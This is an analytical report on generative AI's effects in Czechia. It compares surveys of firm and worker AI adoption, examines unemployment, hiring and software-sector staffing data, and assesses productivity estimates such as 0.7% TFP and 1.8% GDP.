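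The lack of a figure for finance is a serious gap because finance is one of the two most exposed sectors in the brief. The brief cites the European Investment Bank's survey for AI use, but that survey covers only businesses outside finance, according to Ipsos' *EIB Investment Survey 2025*.

ČSOB, a large Czech bank, surveyed 400 small and medium-sized firms and found a similar order for other sectors. Novinky's *Umělá inteligence mění české firmy. Nejvíce ji využívají poradci a IT experti* (2026) reports that AI is spreading fastest in consulting, creative work and IT, and more slowly in agriculture, transport and accommodation.

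### What firms use AI for

Czech firms that use AI mostly start with office work. Boháč's *Umělou inteligenci už používá většina českých firem* reports that 59% of 525 Czech firms surveyed by the consultancy Moore used AI. Of those using it, 43% had it in administration, 43% in marketing, 29% in IT and development, 18% in accounting and finance, and 11% in human resources. 58% of the users had introduced it in only one of these five areas.

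*AI in European firms* (Moučka and Vivodíková, 2026), a box in the Czech National Bank's Winter 2026 Monetary Policy Report, found that European manufacturers use AI most in administration, marketing and accounting, and less in logistics and production. Moučka and Vivodíková suggest that firms prefer cheap tools that are easy to introduce. If Czech manufacturers do the same, AI is reaching their exposed office jobs before their production lines, as one would expect from the brief's scores.

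### Why the brief's figure for firms is so high

Livorova and Švéda say in the brief that nearly half of Czech firms used generative AI in 2025, compared with 37% in the EU. The Statistical Office puts the Czech share at 18% for the same year, even though it also counts other kinds of AI.

The higher figure, 48%, comes from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending institution. *EIB Investment Survey 2025* (Schanz, 2025) bases it on telephone interviews with 482 Czech firms between April and July 2025. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is nine percentage points either way, so chance alone cannot explain the difference between the two figures. According to Moučka and Vivodíková, the Statistical Office surveys about 8,000 of the more than 40,000 Czech firms with at least 10 employees, and about 90% of those surveyed respond.

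The two surveys also weight firms differently. The office counts every firm in the population equally, while the EIB weights firms by value added, roughly their contribution to the country's output. This could make a large difference because large firms use AI more, with 54% using it in the official figures for 2025. If large firms produced half of all value added and 17% of the others used AI, weighting by value added would give about 36%, twice the official figure.

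However, weighting is not the main reason. In the EIB's survey, 49% of micro and small firms used generative AI, compared with 48% of medium and large ones, so giving every firm equal weight would still leave the result close to half.

The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the question and who answered it. The EIB asked about a company's "systematic use of generative AI tools to improve processes" and whether it invested in them in areas such as marketing or customer service. A strict reading of the question should produce a low figure, but a manager whose staff often use ChatGPT might well say yes. Managers interested in new technology may also have been more willing to take part.

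For its *Rok AI 2026* (2026), AMSP ČR, an association of small and medium-sized businesses, had the polling company Ipsos survey 201 owners and directors. Each chose the best description of AI use in their firm. The adoption rate varies widely depending on which answers count as use.

| What counts as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any use, even by individual employees without rules | 90% |
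| At least regular use by several employees | 70% |
| At least a trial in one or two processes | 43% |
| At least active introduction, with a budget or a person in charge | 20% |
| Systematic use across the firm, with a plan and measured results | 3% |

The sample is small and includes 51 self-employed people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if only 3% of these firms were using AI systematically in February 2026, it seems unlikely that 48% of Czech firms were using generative AI systematically in mid-2025. Many of the EIB's respondents probably meant something looser than systematic use.

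Timing may also explain about four percentage points of the gap, because the official adoption rate rose by about 17 points in a year and the survey was carried out three months later.

The better estimate of the share of Czech firms using AI in 2025 is 18%, although it may miss some use that managers don't know about. The brief's "nearly half" is closer to the share of output from firms reporting some use of generative AI, in the sectors the EIB covers. Correcting this figure would not change the 23.2%, because the exposure score does not depend on adoption.

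Mareš (2026) reports in *Česko v AI pasti* that 41% of firms use AI, up from 29% a year earlier. He adds that most Czech businesses use it only superficially.

### Above or below the EU average

Moučka and Vivodíková put the EU average for AI use at 14.6% and write that Czechia is above it. The Czech Statistical Office's *AI v Česku* gives an EU average of 20% for 2025 and places Czechia below it, in 17th place with 18%. Denmark is first with 42%, and Romania is last with 5%.

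Both comparisons are for 2025 and use Eurostat's survey of firms with at least 10 employees, so their EU averages should match. The central bank does not explain the 14.6% in its box. It may be an average from an earlier year or calculated in another way. The office's 20% is the published EU average for the same measure as the Czech 18%, so Czechia was slightly below average.

Czech firms were more likely than EU firms overall to use machine learning and to generate text with AI, but less likely to use AI to analyse text or recognise speech. Moučka and Vivodíková also find above-average AI use in Czech manufacturing and in most areas of trade. In 2025, 15% of Czech trade firms used AI for marketing and sales, among the highest shares in Europe.

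The Czech lead in generating text fits the EIB's finding that the country is ahead in generative AI. But the 11-point lead the EIB found is only slightly larger than the roughly nine-point margin of error for comparing Czechia with the EU.

### How many people use AI at work

In the first half of 2026, 56% of people aged 16 and over used AI applications such as ChatGPT, up from 32% a year earlier, according to Statistical Office figures reported in Prague Daily News' *More Than Half of Czech Republic’s Population Uses AI* (2026). The share was above 90% among those aged 16 to 24 and 17% among those over 65.

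About a third of working people use AI for work. The share is 31% among employees and 46% among the self-employed, whom the brief leaves out. By age, use for work is most common among 25- to 34-year-olds, at 44%.

ČSOB's survey of workers also produced a figure of 56%, but for a different question. Radio Prague International's *More than half of Czech workers use AI at work, survey finds* reported in October 2026 that 56% of Czech workers used AI in their jobs, up from a third in 2024. The comparable official figure is about a third of workers.

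The official figure is more reliable because its method is public. Interviewers visit households that already take part in the labour force survey and complete a questionnaire for every member aged 16 or over, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *Sample survey on ICT usage in households and by individuals*. Radio Prague International does not give ČSOB's sample size or the wording of its questions. If ČSOB surveyed people online, as many pollsters do, its sample would leave out those who rarely use the internet and probably include too many AI users.

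Opinion polls can also define AI more broadly. In spring 2026, CVVM, the public opinion research centre at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asked about "tools based on AI" and found that 72% of respondents used them, 51% at least once a week and 21% less often. The Statistical Office's figure, which covers applications such as chatbots, is 56%.

### Exposed workers who do not use AI

In the official figures for 2025, AI use by occupation does not follow the ranking by exposure. According to Statistika&My, 47% of professionals and 46% of managers used AI for work, compared with 24% of technicians and 17% of clerks. In the model behind the brief, though, clerks are more exposed than managers.

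Professionals may have more freedom to choose their own tools, while clerks often work in systems that their employer controls. AI can still affect clerks' jobs despite their low use of it. If a firm installs software that reads invoices, the clerk who used to type them in will have less typing to do but may never use AI personally. A survey that asks people about their own use would miss this.

Education has a similar effect on use and exposure. Sedlák's *Mladí bez ní nedají ránu a přidávají se i senioři* quotes the office's 2026 results, in which 63% of working graduates used AI, compared with 14% of workers with only basic schooling. The office's wording is not entirely clear on whether these figures cover only use for work.

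In the brief, women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's, but a smaller share of women used AI in 2025 (29%, compared with 34% of men). These figures cover use for any purpose, not only for work.

Among people who did not use AI in 2025, three-quarters saw no reason to. Another 12% would have liked to but did not know how, and only 3% cited security or privacy. Training would help the 12%, but the larger group would first need to see a use for AI.

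### From users to hours

Surveys can show how many people use AI, what they use it for and how they feel about it, but rarely how much work it does. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword one email a month may count as a user, just like a programmer who works with AI all day.

The official figures and the brief together give a rough upper limit on the share of work employees do with AI. If the 31% of employees who use AI for work had average exposure of 23.2% and used AI for everything it could affect, they would be using it for about 7% of the work done by all employees. If users' exposure averaged 40%, because they more often have office jobs, the figure would be about 12%. Actual use is probably much lower, since few people use AI for every suitable task. These estimates don't include software that works without the employee's involvement, which would add to the total.

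About a third of the firms in the AMSP ČR survey reported better output and about a quarter reported direct savings, while another third had seen no effect. These are managers' impressions, not measurements of hours or costs.

### Fear of replacement

Workers' fears are growing along with their use of AI. In ČSOB's survey, 48% worried that AI could take their jobs, up from 39% in 2024. Among people aged 18 to 30, the share rose from 53% to 57%.

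Of those who were worried, 39% expected AI to replace them within five years and another 22% within ten. About 19% of all respondents therefore expected to lose their current job to AI within five years.

About 9% said AI had already taken over their work, up from 2% in 2024. This cannot be read as a count of lost jobs, because 9% of everyone in work would be about half a million people, more than were registered as unemployed in October. Many respondents may have meant that AI now does some of their tasks. Radio Prague International's report also does not make clear whether the 9% refers to all respondents or only to the worried ones. If it refers only to the worried ones, it would be about 4% of all respondents.

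In *Mladí se bojí o uplatnění na trhu práce ještě více než padesátníci*, Matějková (2026) reports that young people are more afraid for their job prospects than people in their fifties, although they overestimate the influence of AI. They have some reason for concern, since she finds that Czech firms are not dismissing workers on a large scale but are cutting back on hiring, especially of the youngest workers.

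## Hiring, dismissals and unemployment so far

There is little sign yet that Czech workers in exposed jobs are losing them in large numbers. Unemployment is higher than a year ago, but it is lowest in Prague, where exposure is among the highest. Hiring has changed more clearly. Many software firms have stopped replacing people who leave, and young people are taking longer to find a first job. Weak demand and cost cutting would have much the same effect as AI, and the Czech data published so far are not enough to tell these causes apart.

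### Official unemployment and vacancies

Registered unemployment has been about half a percentage point higher in 2026 than in 2025. The table shows Labour Office figures reported by Týden.cz and, for October, by Hospodářské noviny.

| Month in 2026 | Unemployment rate | Rate a year earlier | Registered jobseekers | Registered vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 4.8% | 4.2% | 356,134 | 99,854 |
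| August | 5.0% | 4.5% | 373,891 | 99,274 |
| September | 5.0% | 4.5% | 368,377 | 104,359 |
| October | 5.0% | 4.6% | 370,226 | 106,252 |

In June and August, the register held about 40,000 more people than a year earlier. By September, the difference had fallen to 30,452, according to Novinky's *Nezaměstnaných v září mírně ubylo, volných míst je více* (2026). Augustová reports that the unemployment rate used for EU comparisons rose by 0.1 percentage points between September and October.

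Registered vacancies have also risen, from 95,117 in August 2025 to 99,274 a year later, Týden.cz reported. When demand for labour falls, unemployment usually rises and vacancies drop, so a rise in both fits better with the mismatch between jobseekers and openings that Czech analysts describe. AI could add to that mismatch by removing office jobs while building sites and warehouses kept hiring, but national totals cannot show whether it has. The register also probably undercounts vacancies more for office jobs than for manual ones.

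The regional figures are slightly more informative. Between June and October, the unemployment rate rose by 0.1 percentage points in Prague, 0.2 in the Ústí region and 0.3 in the Moravian-Silesian region, an industrial area in the north-east. If AI were already destroying many office jobs, Prague should have had one of the larger increases. Labour offices count people where they live, so some dismissed Prague office workers would register in the surrounding districts. But unemployment in Prague-East and Prague-West was below 3% in October and, according to Týden.cz, in June.

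This evidence can rule out only a large effect. In October alone, 53,730 people joined the register and 38,875 left it for a new job. A few hundred dismissed programmers or clerks would not visibly change those totals.

### Managers and young people

Managers are the one occupational group that stands out in the Labour Office's records. More of them registered as unemployed in August 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to Prokeš (2026), in *Manažerský Titanic zatím Česko míjí*. He connects this with the stagnation of the German economy, on which Czech industry depends. Carmakers, banks and the chemicals company BASF have been dismissing managers in Germany. Experts told him there had been no mass dismissals of managers in Czechia so far.

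Registrations exceeded the 2025 total in one month, so they were more than 12 times the 2025 monthly average, a surprisingly large increase. A change in how labour offices record occupations might explain part of it. The pattern also does not follow the exposure scores, since clerks score higher than managers in the model behind the brief.

Matějková reported in November that young people's difficulty is getting hired in the first place. Two months earlier, in *Jsou nevděční a nemají zkušenosti* (2026), she reported that school leavers and graduates were taking longer and longer to find a first job. She attributes rising unemployment among people under 30 in developed countries to both cost-cutting by companies and AI, and sees Czechia starting to follow.

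Employers give other reasons, complaining that young applicants are poorly prepared and want too much money. Martin Mallo, who runs the recruitment agency Grafton, partly blames employers, who in his view do not want to hire new graduates or do not know how.

Graduates also join the register every autumn, so a rise in September is normal. Comparing September 2026 with earlier Septembers, for graduates of similar schools and courses, would show whether the 2026 figure was unusual. To test the role of AI, the comparison would also have to separate graduates seeking exposed work, such as accounting, from those seeking work as nurses or electricians.

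### Software and technology firms

The most detailed Czech evidence concerns software. Brejlová's article *Firmy v Česku už kvůli AI nenabírají, nebo rovnou propouštějí*, published on the technology news site Lupa in November 2026, contains two sets of data.

The Association of Software Agencies (ASWA) polled 11 of its member firms. Some had already dismissed people whose work AI had taken over, cutting 13 full-time posts in total, mostly those of junior and less experienced developers. Others had chosen not to fill posts that they once would have filled. Many of the firms said AI wrote more than half of their code.

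That is direct evidence of substitution, because the firms themselves say AI took over the work. But 11 firms are too few to represent the industry, and we can't tell whether 13 posts is a large share of their jobs without knowing how many people they employ.

The other data set covers far more firms. Alister, a project of the investment fund Miton, follows people in the Czech technology sector through their online profiles. Nine in ten firms with at least 30 developers did not expand their development teams in 2025, and just under a third shrank them.

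Alister counts a firm as shrinking if it replaced fewer than 70% of the IT workers who left. If 20 of a firm's 100 developers leave and it hires 15 replacements, it has five fewer developers but does not count as shrinking, because it replaced 75%. The share of firms that ended up with fewer developers is therefore probably higher than a third.

Only 14 of 320 firms, or about 4%, had a wave of departures within a single month, as a round of dismissals would produce. At the other firms, people left voluntarily and their employers did not replace them, according to Miton's Markéta Pařízek. She sees neither a large wave of dismissals nor growth. Smaller firms had steeper falls, but she gives them less weight because one departure can change a small team's result.

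Finding another job has also become harder. Alister checks whether people who leave a job show a new employer on their profile within three months. The analysis follows about 12,000 departures a year from a database of about 220,000 people, including product and project managers. People who left a job in 2025 were 8% less likely to show a new employer in that time than those who left in 2018 and 2019. Developers took longer to find work in 2025 than in any other year since 2018.

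Little of this would show up in the national statistics. If, hypothetically, 60% of leavers used to find a job within three months, an 8% fall would lower that share to about 55%. Of 12,000 leavers, nearly 600 more would still be without a new employer after three months. That would matter a great deal in the software industry, but it is less than 0.2% of registered jobseekers.

### Dismissals that employers attribute to AI

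Several well-known Czech technology companies have cut staff and named AI as a reason. Mews, which makes hotel software, announced that it would dismiss about 200 of its 1,350 employees (about 15%) because of changes brought by AI. Shortly afterwards, employees founded a trade union, which is rare in the industry. Productboard, another software company, also gave AI as a reason for dismissals.

A group in finance, one of the two most exposed sectors in the brief, has also announced dismissals. In spring 2026, the Czech company said it would dismiss about a third of its employees while substantially raising revenue and profit, and that AI would let it handle the growth. In *První česká oběť umělé inteligence?*, Němec (2026) describes the speculation that followed about whether other firms would do the same. His subtitle suggests that AI's first Czech victims may be jobs that are never created.

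An employer's explanation for job cuts is weak evidence, however. Brejlová points out that it is often unclear how far employers are using AI as a cover, since blaming it sounds better than admitting that business is bad. The firm's later results offer a partial check. If the financial group serves more customers with a third fewer staff, and has not moved the work to contractors, its explanation will be more convincing. If revenue falls along with the number of employees, weak demand will look like the more likely cause.

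Czech firms have had reasons other than AI to be cautious about hiring. Some still face weak foreign demand, according to the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, although its survey found that employers planned to hire considerably more people than they dismissed in the last quarter of 2026. Many software companies around the world hired heavily during the pandemic and have been correcting that since, so a team that doubled in 2021 might have stopped growing by 2025 even without AI.

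The fall in junior hiring is also inconclusive, because an ordinary slowdown would hurt young workers too. Leaving a post empty is cheaper and less painful than dismissing someone, so firms that want to save money usually cut hiring first, and people looking for a first job suffer most. The evidence for an AI effect would be stronger if firms cut junior hiring in exposed occupations but kept taking on juniors for other work.

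### The central bank's own staff cuts

The Czech National Bank's own dismissals show how the explanation for job cuts can change. Its governor, Aleš Michl, has said that the bank dismissed 5% of its staff because its work could be done more productively. The headline of Sedlák's *ČNB založila sekci pro AI* attributes dismissals at the bank to the use of AI.

Michl's statement comes from *Stavíme ČNB s AI v základech a digitální korunou*, an interview on the Czech National Bank's website. In the passage that Sedlák quotes, the interviewer asks what the bank uses or will use AI for, and Michl answers that it is for tidying up the institution's processes. He then says the bank has already let 5% of its people go, but not because they were bad at their jobs. He adds that the bank has given cybersecurity and technology an unlimited budget.

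He gave higher productivity as the reason for the dismissals. The question was about AI, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he meant AI, but he did not say in that passage that AI had replaced the people who left.

The Czech National Bank gave a different reason at the time for its 2023 cuts. Its announcement, *CNB records a profit of CZK 55.1 billion in 2023*, presents them as a way to save money and does not mention AI. In it, Michl said that the board had inherited a cumulative loss of CZK 487 billion and had responded first by streamlining the bank's operations. The bank cut the number of positions by 5.1% and the number of departments from 17 to 14.

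A third account, between these two, is Michl's speaker biography from the Singapore FinTech Festival, *Aleš Michl*. It describes the 5.1% cut as part of the streamlining in 2023 and adds that AI has taken over some of the abolished positions, but does not give a number.

The accounts are compatible if the bank abolished the positions to save money and later used AI for some of the work. The timing supports this order. ChatGPT had been available for only a few months when the cuts began, and most of the bank's AI projects that Sedlák lists came later, such as a 2025 test of language models on inflation forecasts. The 5% is therefore better evidence of cost cutting than of AI replacing central bankers.

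The bank's more recent decisions resemble the hiring freeze in software. On 1 August 2026, it created an AI division in its information systems department. Janis Aliapulios, a former adviser to the board, leads the division, which brings together work that had been spread across several parts of the bank. It uses existing staff and does not increase the total number of positions (Czech National Bank, *New AI Division to be established in the Information Systems Department*, 2026).

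AI has also helped the bank handle a surge of applications under the EU's rules on crypto-assets. Without AI, the bank might have taken longer or hired more people. If it would have hired more people, AI prevented those jobs, and a count of dismissals would not include them.

### What studies in other countries have found

Researchers abroad have tested whether employment falls in exposed occupations, with differing results. A European Central Bank analysis finds a large gap between more and less exposed US occupations, and a study of US payrolls finds employment losses among young workers. Danish researchers find almost no effect.

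In Pension Policy International's *AI and the US labour market*, European Central Bank economists sorted US occupations by the risk that AI would replace workers. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations, such as graphic designers and economists, and rose by 13% in low-risk ones, such as electricians and high school teachers. The high-risk group's share of all jobs fell from 35% to 33%.

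They then compared each year from 2020 to 2025 with 2019, allowing for developments specific to each industry. High-risk occupations still grew by about 15 percentage points less than low-risk ones. The gap was about 17 points before this adjustment, so the mix of industries explains little of it.

Generative AI cannot account for all of the 15 points, because the gap had begun to open before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although it widened faster afterwards. The adjustment also cannot remove influences that differ between occupations in the same industry, such as the growth of remote work or the movement of office jobs abroad. The economists regard the evidence of an effect on total US employment as still inconclusive.

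Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used more detailed monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, which cover millions of workers. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations was stable or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate work.

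The main analysis compares occupations within the same firm. If a company loses customers and cuts all its staff equally, the comparison shows no effect. This makes weak demand a less likely explanation, although a firm might still cut its young programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having hired too many of them in 2021.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, covering 11 exposed occupations that included accountants, office clerks and software developers. The researchers linked the answers to official records and compared changes in earnings and working hours between chatbot users and non-users. They found no significant effect in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

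The age of the workers explains part of the disagreement. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their number reduces the occupation's total employment by only about 1%. A serious effect on graduates could therefore barely show in an average across all ages.

The studies also measure different things. The Danish comparison measures whether using AI changes the pay or hours of people who already have a job, so it leaves out graduates who were never hired. The US studies count jobs, so they capture a fall in hiring, but they measure only how exposed an occupation is, not whether a particular employer uses AI. The Danish surveys also took place in 2023 and 2024, when AI was less capable and fewer firms had reorganised work around it.

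Comparisons between firms tend to give more favourable results. European Central Bank economists cite US research in which firms that adopted AI increased their total employment, with large differences between occupations. They also cite a survey of European firms in which heavy users of AI were more likely to hire. Growing firms may be more willing to invest in AI, so neither result shows that AI caused the hiring.

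For Czechia, timing matters more than the choice between these studies. Only 18% of Czech firms used AI in 2025, so even a perfect study of Czech employment up to that year would mostly cover the period before firms adopted it.

### How a Czech study could test for an effect

Livorova and Švéda already have much of what they would need to check whether employment in exposed occupations has grown more slowly since 2022. They could do so by attaching their exposure scores to earlier and later rounds of the earnings survey.

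The study would need data from before 2022. If the number of typists was already falling by 3% a year, another 3% fall in 2026 would not be evidence of an effect from AI. The US payroll data show why the study would also need separate results for people in their early twenties.

Comparing jobs by exposure alone would not be enough to isolate AI's effect on employment, because high interest rates or weak exports might affect office jobs and factory jobs differently. A stronger test would also compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Researchers could identify the adopters by linking the Czech Statistical Office's survey of AI use to the earnings records. The table illustrates the calculation with invented employment figures that start at 100.

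| Type of firm | Occupations | Before | After | Exposed minus less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI | Highly exposed | 100 | 92 | −6 |
| Adopted AI | Less exposed | 100 | 98 | |
| Did not adopt AI | Highly exposed | 100 | 95 | −4 |
| Did not adopt AI | Less exposed | 100 | 99 | |

Highly exposed occupations did worse by six points in the firms with AI and by four points in the firms without it. Only the two-point difference is evidence that adoption had an effect.

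This estimate will be too small if firms with AI win customers from firms without it, because the second group then loses jobs because of AI too. It will be too large if firms adopt AI because they were already planning to save on office staff. Researchers could check for such plans by comparing how the two groups of firms developed before adoption.

Researchers could use the earnings survey to follow large firms from year to year, but its sample would rarely include the same small firm twice. The survey also leaves out freelancers, whose contracts employers can end more easily than those of employees.

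Social security records could fill some of these gaps, because they follow people from one employer to the next. They would show whether a payroll clerk who left a bank found another job, moved to lower-paid work or stopped working. Researchers would also need each person's occupation, which they could take from the earnings survey for anyone who appears in both.

The Labour Office could provide a simpler check much sooner. It can evidently count unemployed managers, so it could publish the same monthly count for accountants, office clerks and programmers, by age. These counts would show whether the people now joining the register come from the occupations at the top of the brief's ranking, though they would not prove that AI was the cause.

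## Productivity, growth, prices and bank risk

Experiments show that AI can save a lot of time on some office tasks, but economists expect small gains for the Czech economy as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* cites estimates of a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity (output not explained by the quantity of labour and capital) and a rise of about 1.8% in GDP. Livorova and Švéda also argue that AI could affect inflation and the risks banks face, but they do not estimate either effect.

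### Experiments with writing and programming

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. Weaker workers benefited most.

*Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that introduced an AI coding tool in September 2023. It compares programmers who had the tool with a control group over the six weeks before and after its launch. The tool raised output by more than 50% on average, according to slides from a later speech by Gambacorta. The gains were statistically significant only among junior staff, according to a summary of the study on the website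 nocash.ro.

The study counted lines of code, and more lines do not always mean better software. Programmers also do other work, such as finding out what customers need. If writing code takes two days of a five-day week, raising coding output by 50% saves two-thirds of a day, or 13% of the week.

### The experiment at the Slovak central bank

Central bank staff spend much of their time reading, writing and analysing data, as do the finance and administration employees whom the brief ranks among the most exposed. In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) had employees of the National Bank of Slovakia complete tasks that resembled normal work, and chose at random who could use generative AI. Random choice matters because volunteers might have been better at using AI than their colleagues.

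Marsal and Perkowski found that AI greatly improved quality and efficiency for most participants. It helped considerably more with non-routine tasks than routine ones. They also found some evidence that it helps more with cognitive and specialist work, but these differences were smaller. Less skilled employees gained most in quality, while more skilled ones gained in efficiency.

Employees in routine jobs improved more than their colleagues, although AI was less useful for routine tasks. An invented example shows how both can be true. AI raises a records clerk's output by 20% on filing and 60% on answering unusual enquiries, while an economist at the same bank gains 10% on filing and 40% on enquiries. The clerk gains more than the economist on each task, but both gain less on filing, so a clerk who files documents all day gains only 20%.

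An employer could benefit from reassigning tasks once its staff have AI. In a simulation by Marsal and Perkowski, doing so raised the Slovak central bank's output by 7.3%. This is the estimated gain from reassignment, not the measured effect of giving staff AI.

The experiment also suggests that exposure is a poor guide to the size of the gain. The AISA index scores jobs higher if they need easier skills, and many of these are routine office jobs. If AI helps more with non-routine work, a clerk with 45% exposure could gain less than an analyst with 30%.

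Marsal presented an earlier version at the Czech National Bank in April 2025. The abstract in the Czech National Bank's *Generative AI as Routine-Biased Technical Change* (2025) reported improvements for "the vast majority" of participants. In the July paper this became "the majority", but the main findings stayed the same.

A similar experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, which the brief does not cite, had less consistent results. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) found that people with AI did a document task 17% better and 34% faster, but the overall results were mixed, so the benefit depends on the task even within a central bank.

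### Average gains and time saved at work

The best-known experiments report larger productivity gains than most research. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) reviewed 45 studies of people using generative AI for real work. The 20 studies that gave a percentage gain in their abstract reported an average of about 33%. Coupé and Wu's preferred average across all 1,161 estimates they could express as percentages was 17%.

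The true average may be lower still, because researchers are more likely to publish a large effect than a small one. One standard correction for this reduced the average to 7.4%, while another left it at about 17%. Coupé and Wu warn that a 17% gain on a task does not mean employers need 17% fewer workers, since a job contains many tasks and AI cannot speed up all of them.

Surveys of workers give a better idea of the effect on a whole week. The brief cites a US survey by Bick and co-authors in which users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week (St. Louis Fed, *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*). In a European Central Bank survey of 11 euro area countries, users saved a median of three hours a week (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026).

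Those three hours are 7.7% of users' working time. About half of workers used AI and saved time with it, so the saving across all workers was about 3.8%, according to the European Central Bank passage quoted in Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*. Czechia was not in the survey. If the 31% of Czech employees who use AI for work saved 5.4% to 7.7% of their hours, the saving across all employees would be 1.7% to 2.4% of hours.

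Saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce more. An accounts clerk who finishes the invoices an hour early may have no more invoices to process. Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output* reports that AI reduced working time in South Korea by 3.9%, or 1.5 hours a week, but central bank researchers there found that this did not raise output. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found only modest productivity gains in Denmark.

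The European Central Bank economists are somewhat more optimistic. They put the gain in euro area productivity at about 0.35 percentage points a year, according to Cyprus Mail.

### European firms that adopt AI

Firms that use AI are often more productive than firms that do not, but this alone does not show that AI is the reason. Well-run, profitable firms are more likely to try new technology, and they would probably be more productive even without AI.

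Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues designed their study *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, published in January 2026, to avoid this problem. They used data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. They used the adoption rate among similar US firms in place of each European firm's own decision to adopt AI. They matched firms by sector, size, investment intensity and other characteristics, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*.

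Whether a Czech machinery maker with 300 employees uses AI may depend on how good its managers are, but their ability doesn't affect how many similar American firms use AI. The US rate reflects how useful AI is to that kind of firm. So if the kinds of firms that use AI more in the US are also more productive in Europe, AI is a more likely explanation than good management.

With this method, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%. They find no reduction in employment in the short run. Most of the gains went to medium and large firms.

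The method does not rule out every other explanation. If worldwide demand for software is growing, software firms on both sides of the Atlantic may adopt AI while becoming more productive for other reasons. The result also does not cover banks and insurers, which belong to one of the two most exposed sectors in the brief.

The 4% cannot be compared directly with the 0.7% estimate for Czechia because it is a gain in labour productivity, or output per unit of labour. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to more capital per worker. A firm that spends heavily on software and computers can raise output per worker by 4%, but its total factor productivity will rise by less, because that measure also accounts for the extra capital.

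### From tasks to the whole economy

To estimate a national gain, economists multiply four shares:

Gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks where using AI pays × saving in labour costs per task × labour's share of all costs

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this approach in 2024 to estimate the effect on the United States. The table compares his figures with those for an invented economy.

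| Input | Invented economy | Acemoglu's US estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 25% | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 20% | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs per task | 30% | 27% |
| Labour's share of costs | 60% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.9% | 0.7% |

In the invented economy, AI can affect a quarter of all tasks, but employers find it worth using for only a fifth of those, or 5% of all tasks. AI cuts the labour costs of that 5% by 30%, which lowers the economy's labour costs by 1.5%. Labour makes up 60% of all costs, so total costs fall by 0.9%.

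This calculation shows why gains of 30% or 40% in an experiment become less than 1% for a country. The result also depends on the assumed saving. Acemoglu's 27% is the average from only two studies, according to Coupé and Wu. Replacing it with their 17% would cut the US gain from 0.7% to a little over 0.4%.

The formula works only for small improvements in existing work. It leaves out new industries and faster scientific discovery, so it would miss much of the effect if AI transformed the economy.

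### The 0.7% estimate for Czechia

Misch and colleagues applied Acemoglu's method to 31 European countries. They assume the gains arrive within five years, rather than the ten in Acemoglu's estimate, because AI's abilities and the share of tasks where it is profitable to use are likely to change over a longer period. They ran 44 scenarios with different assumptions about exposure and adoption. In the one they consider most plausible, total factor productivity rises by about 1.1% in Europe as a whole.

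The brief gives the Czech figure from this study as 0.7%, or about 0.14 percentage points a year if spread evenly over the five years. Acemoglu's estimate for the United States is also 0.7%, but it covers a different period.

Misch and colleagues expect richer countries to gain more, mainly because an hour of saved work is worth more where wages are high. The mix of industries also affects the gains. Luxembourg, with high wages and a large financial sector, would gain 2%, more than four times as much as Romania. Lower wages and a large manufacturing sector probably explain why the Czech figure is below the European average.

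On average, the study assumes that using AI pays for 18% of the tasks it can affect. This is not the share of firms using AI, although that was also 18% in Czechia in 2025. Using the brief's own exposure figure with this rate and Acemoglu's other inputs gives almost the same result:

23.2% × 18% × 27% × 57% = 0.64%

The match is only approximate. The brief counts every employee equally, while Misch and colleagues give more weight to better-paid work. Better-paid Czech employees are more exposed on average, so weighting by pay would raise the 23.2%. Lower Czech wages would probably reduce the 18%.

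The 18% is also the input most likely to be too low, because Misch and colleagues derived it from Acemoglu's 23%, which is Svanberg and co-authors' figure for costly computer vision systems. Svanberg and co-authors estimate that the US rate could be about 80%, three and a half times as high, if AI became much cheaper. A similar increase would raise the Czech gain from 0.7% to about 2.4%.

Regulation could reduce Europe's gain from AI. Misch and colleagues considered occupational licensing rules, the EU's AI Act and data privacy laws. If these rules halved exposure in the work they cover, the gain would be more than 30% smaller. The halving is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate of what the rules do.

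Misch and colleagues assume that AI's abilities stay constant over the five years. AI has already improved considerably since they published the study in April 2025, so 0.7% is better read as a cautious estimate than as an upper limit.

### The 1.8% estimate for GDP

The second Czech estimate is harder to assess. In the brief, Livorova and Švéda report that Auer and Švéda expect Czech GDP to be around 1.8% higher "given the actual level of AI capabilities". They cite Auer and Švéda's paper as forthcoming but leave it out of their reference list. They also do not say how long the gain would take, how many firms would have to adopt AI or how the model works.

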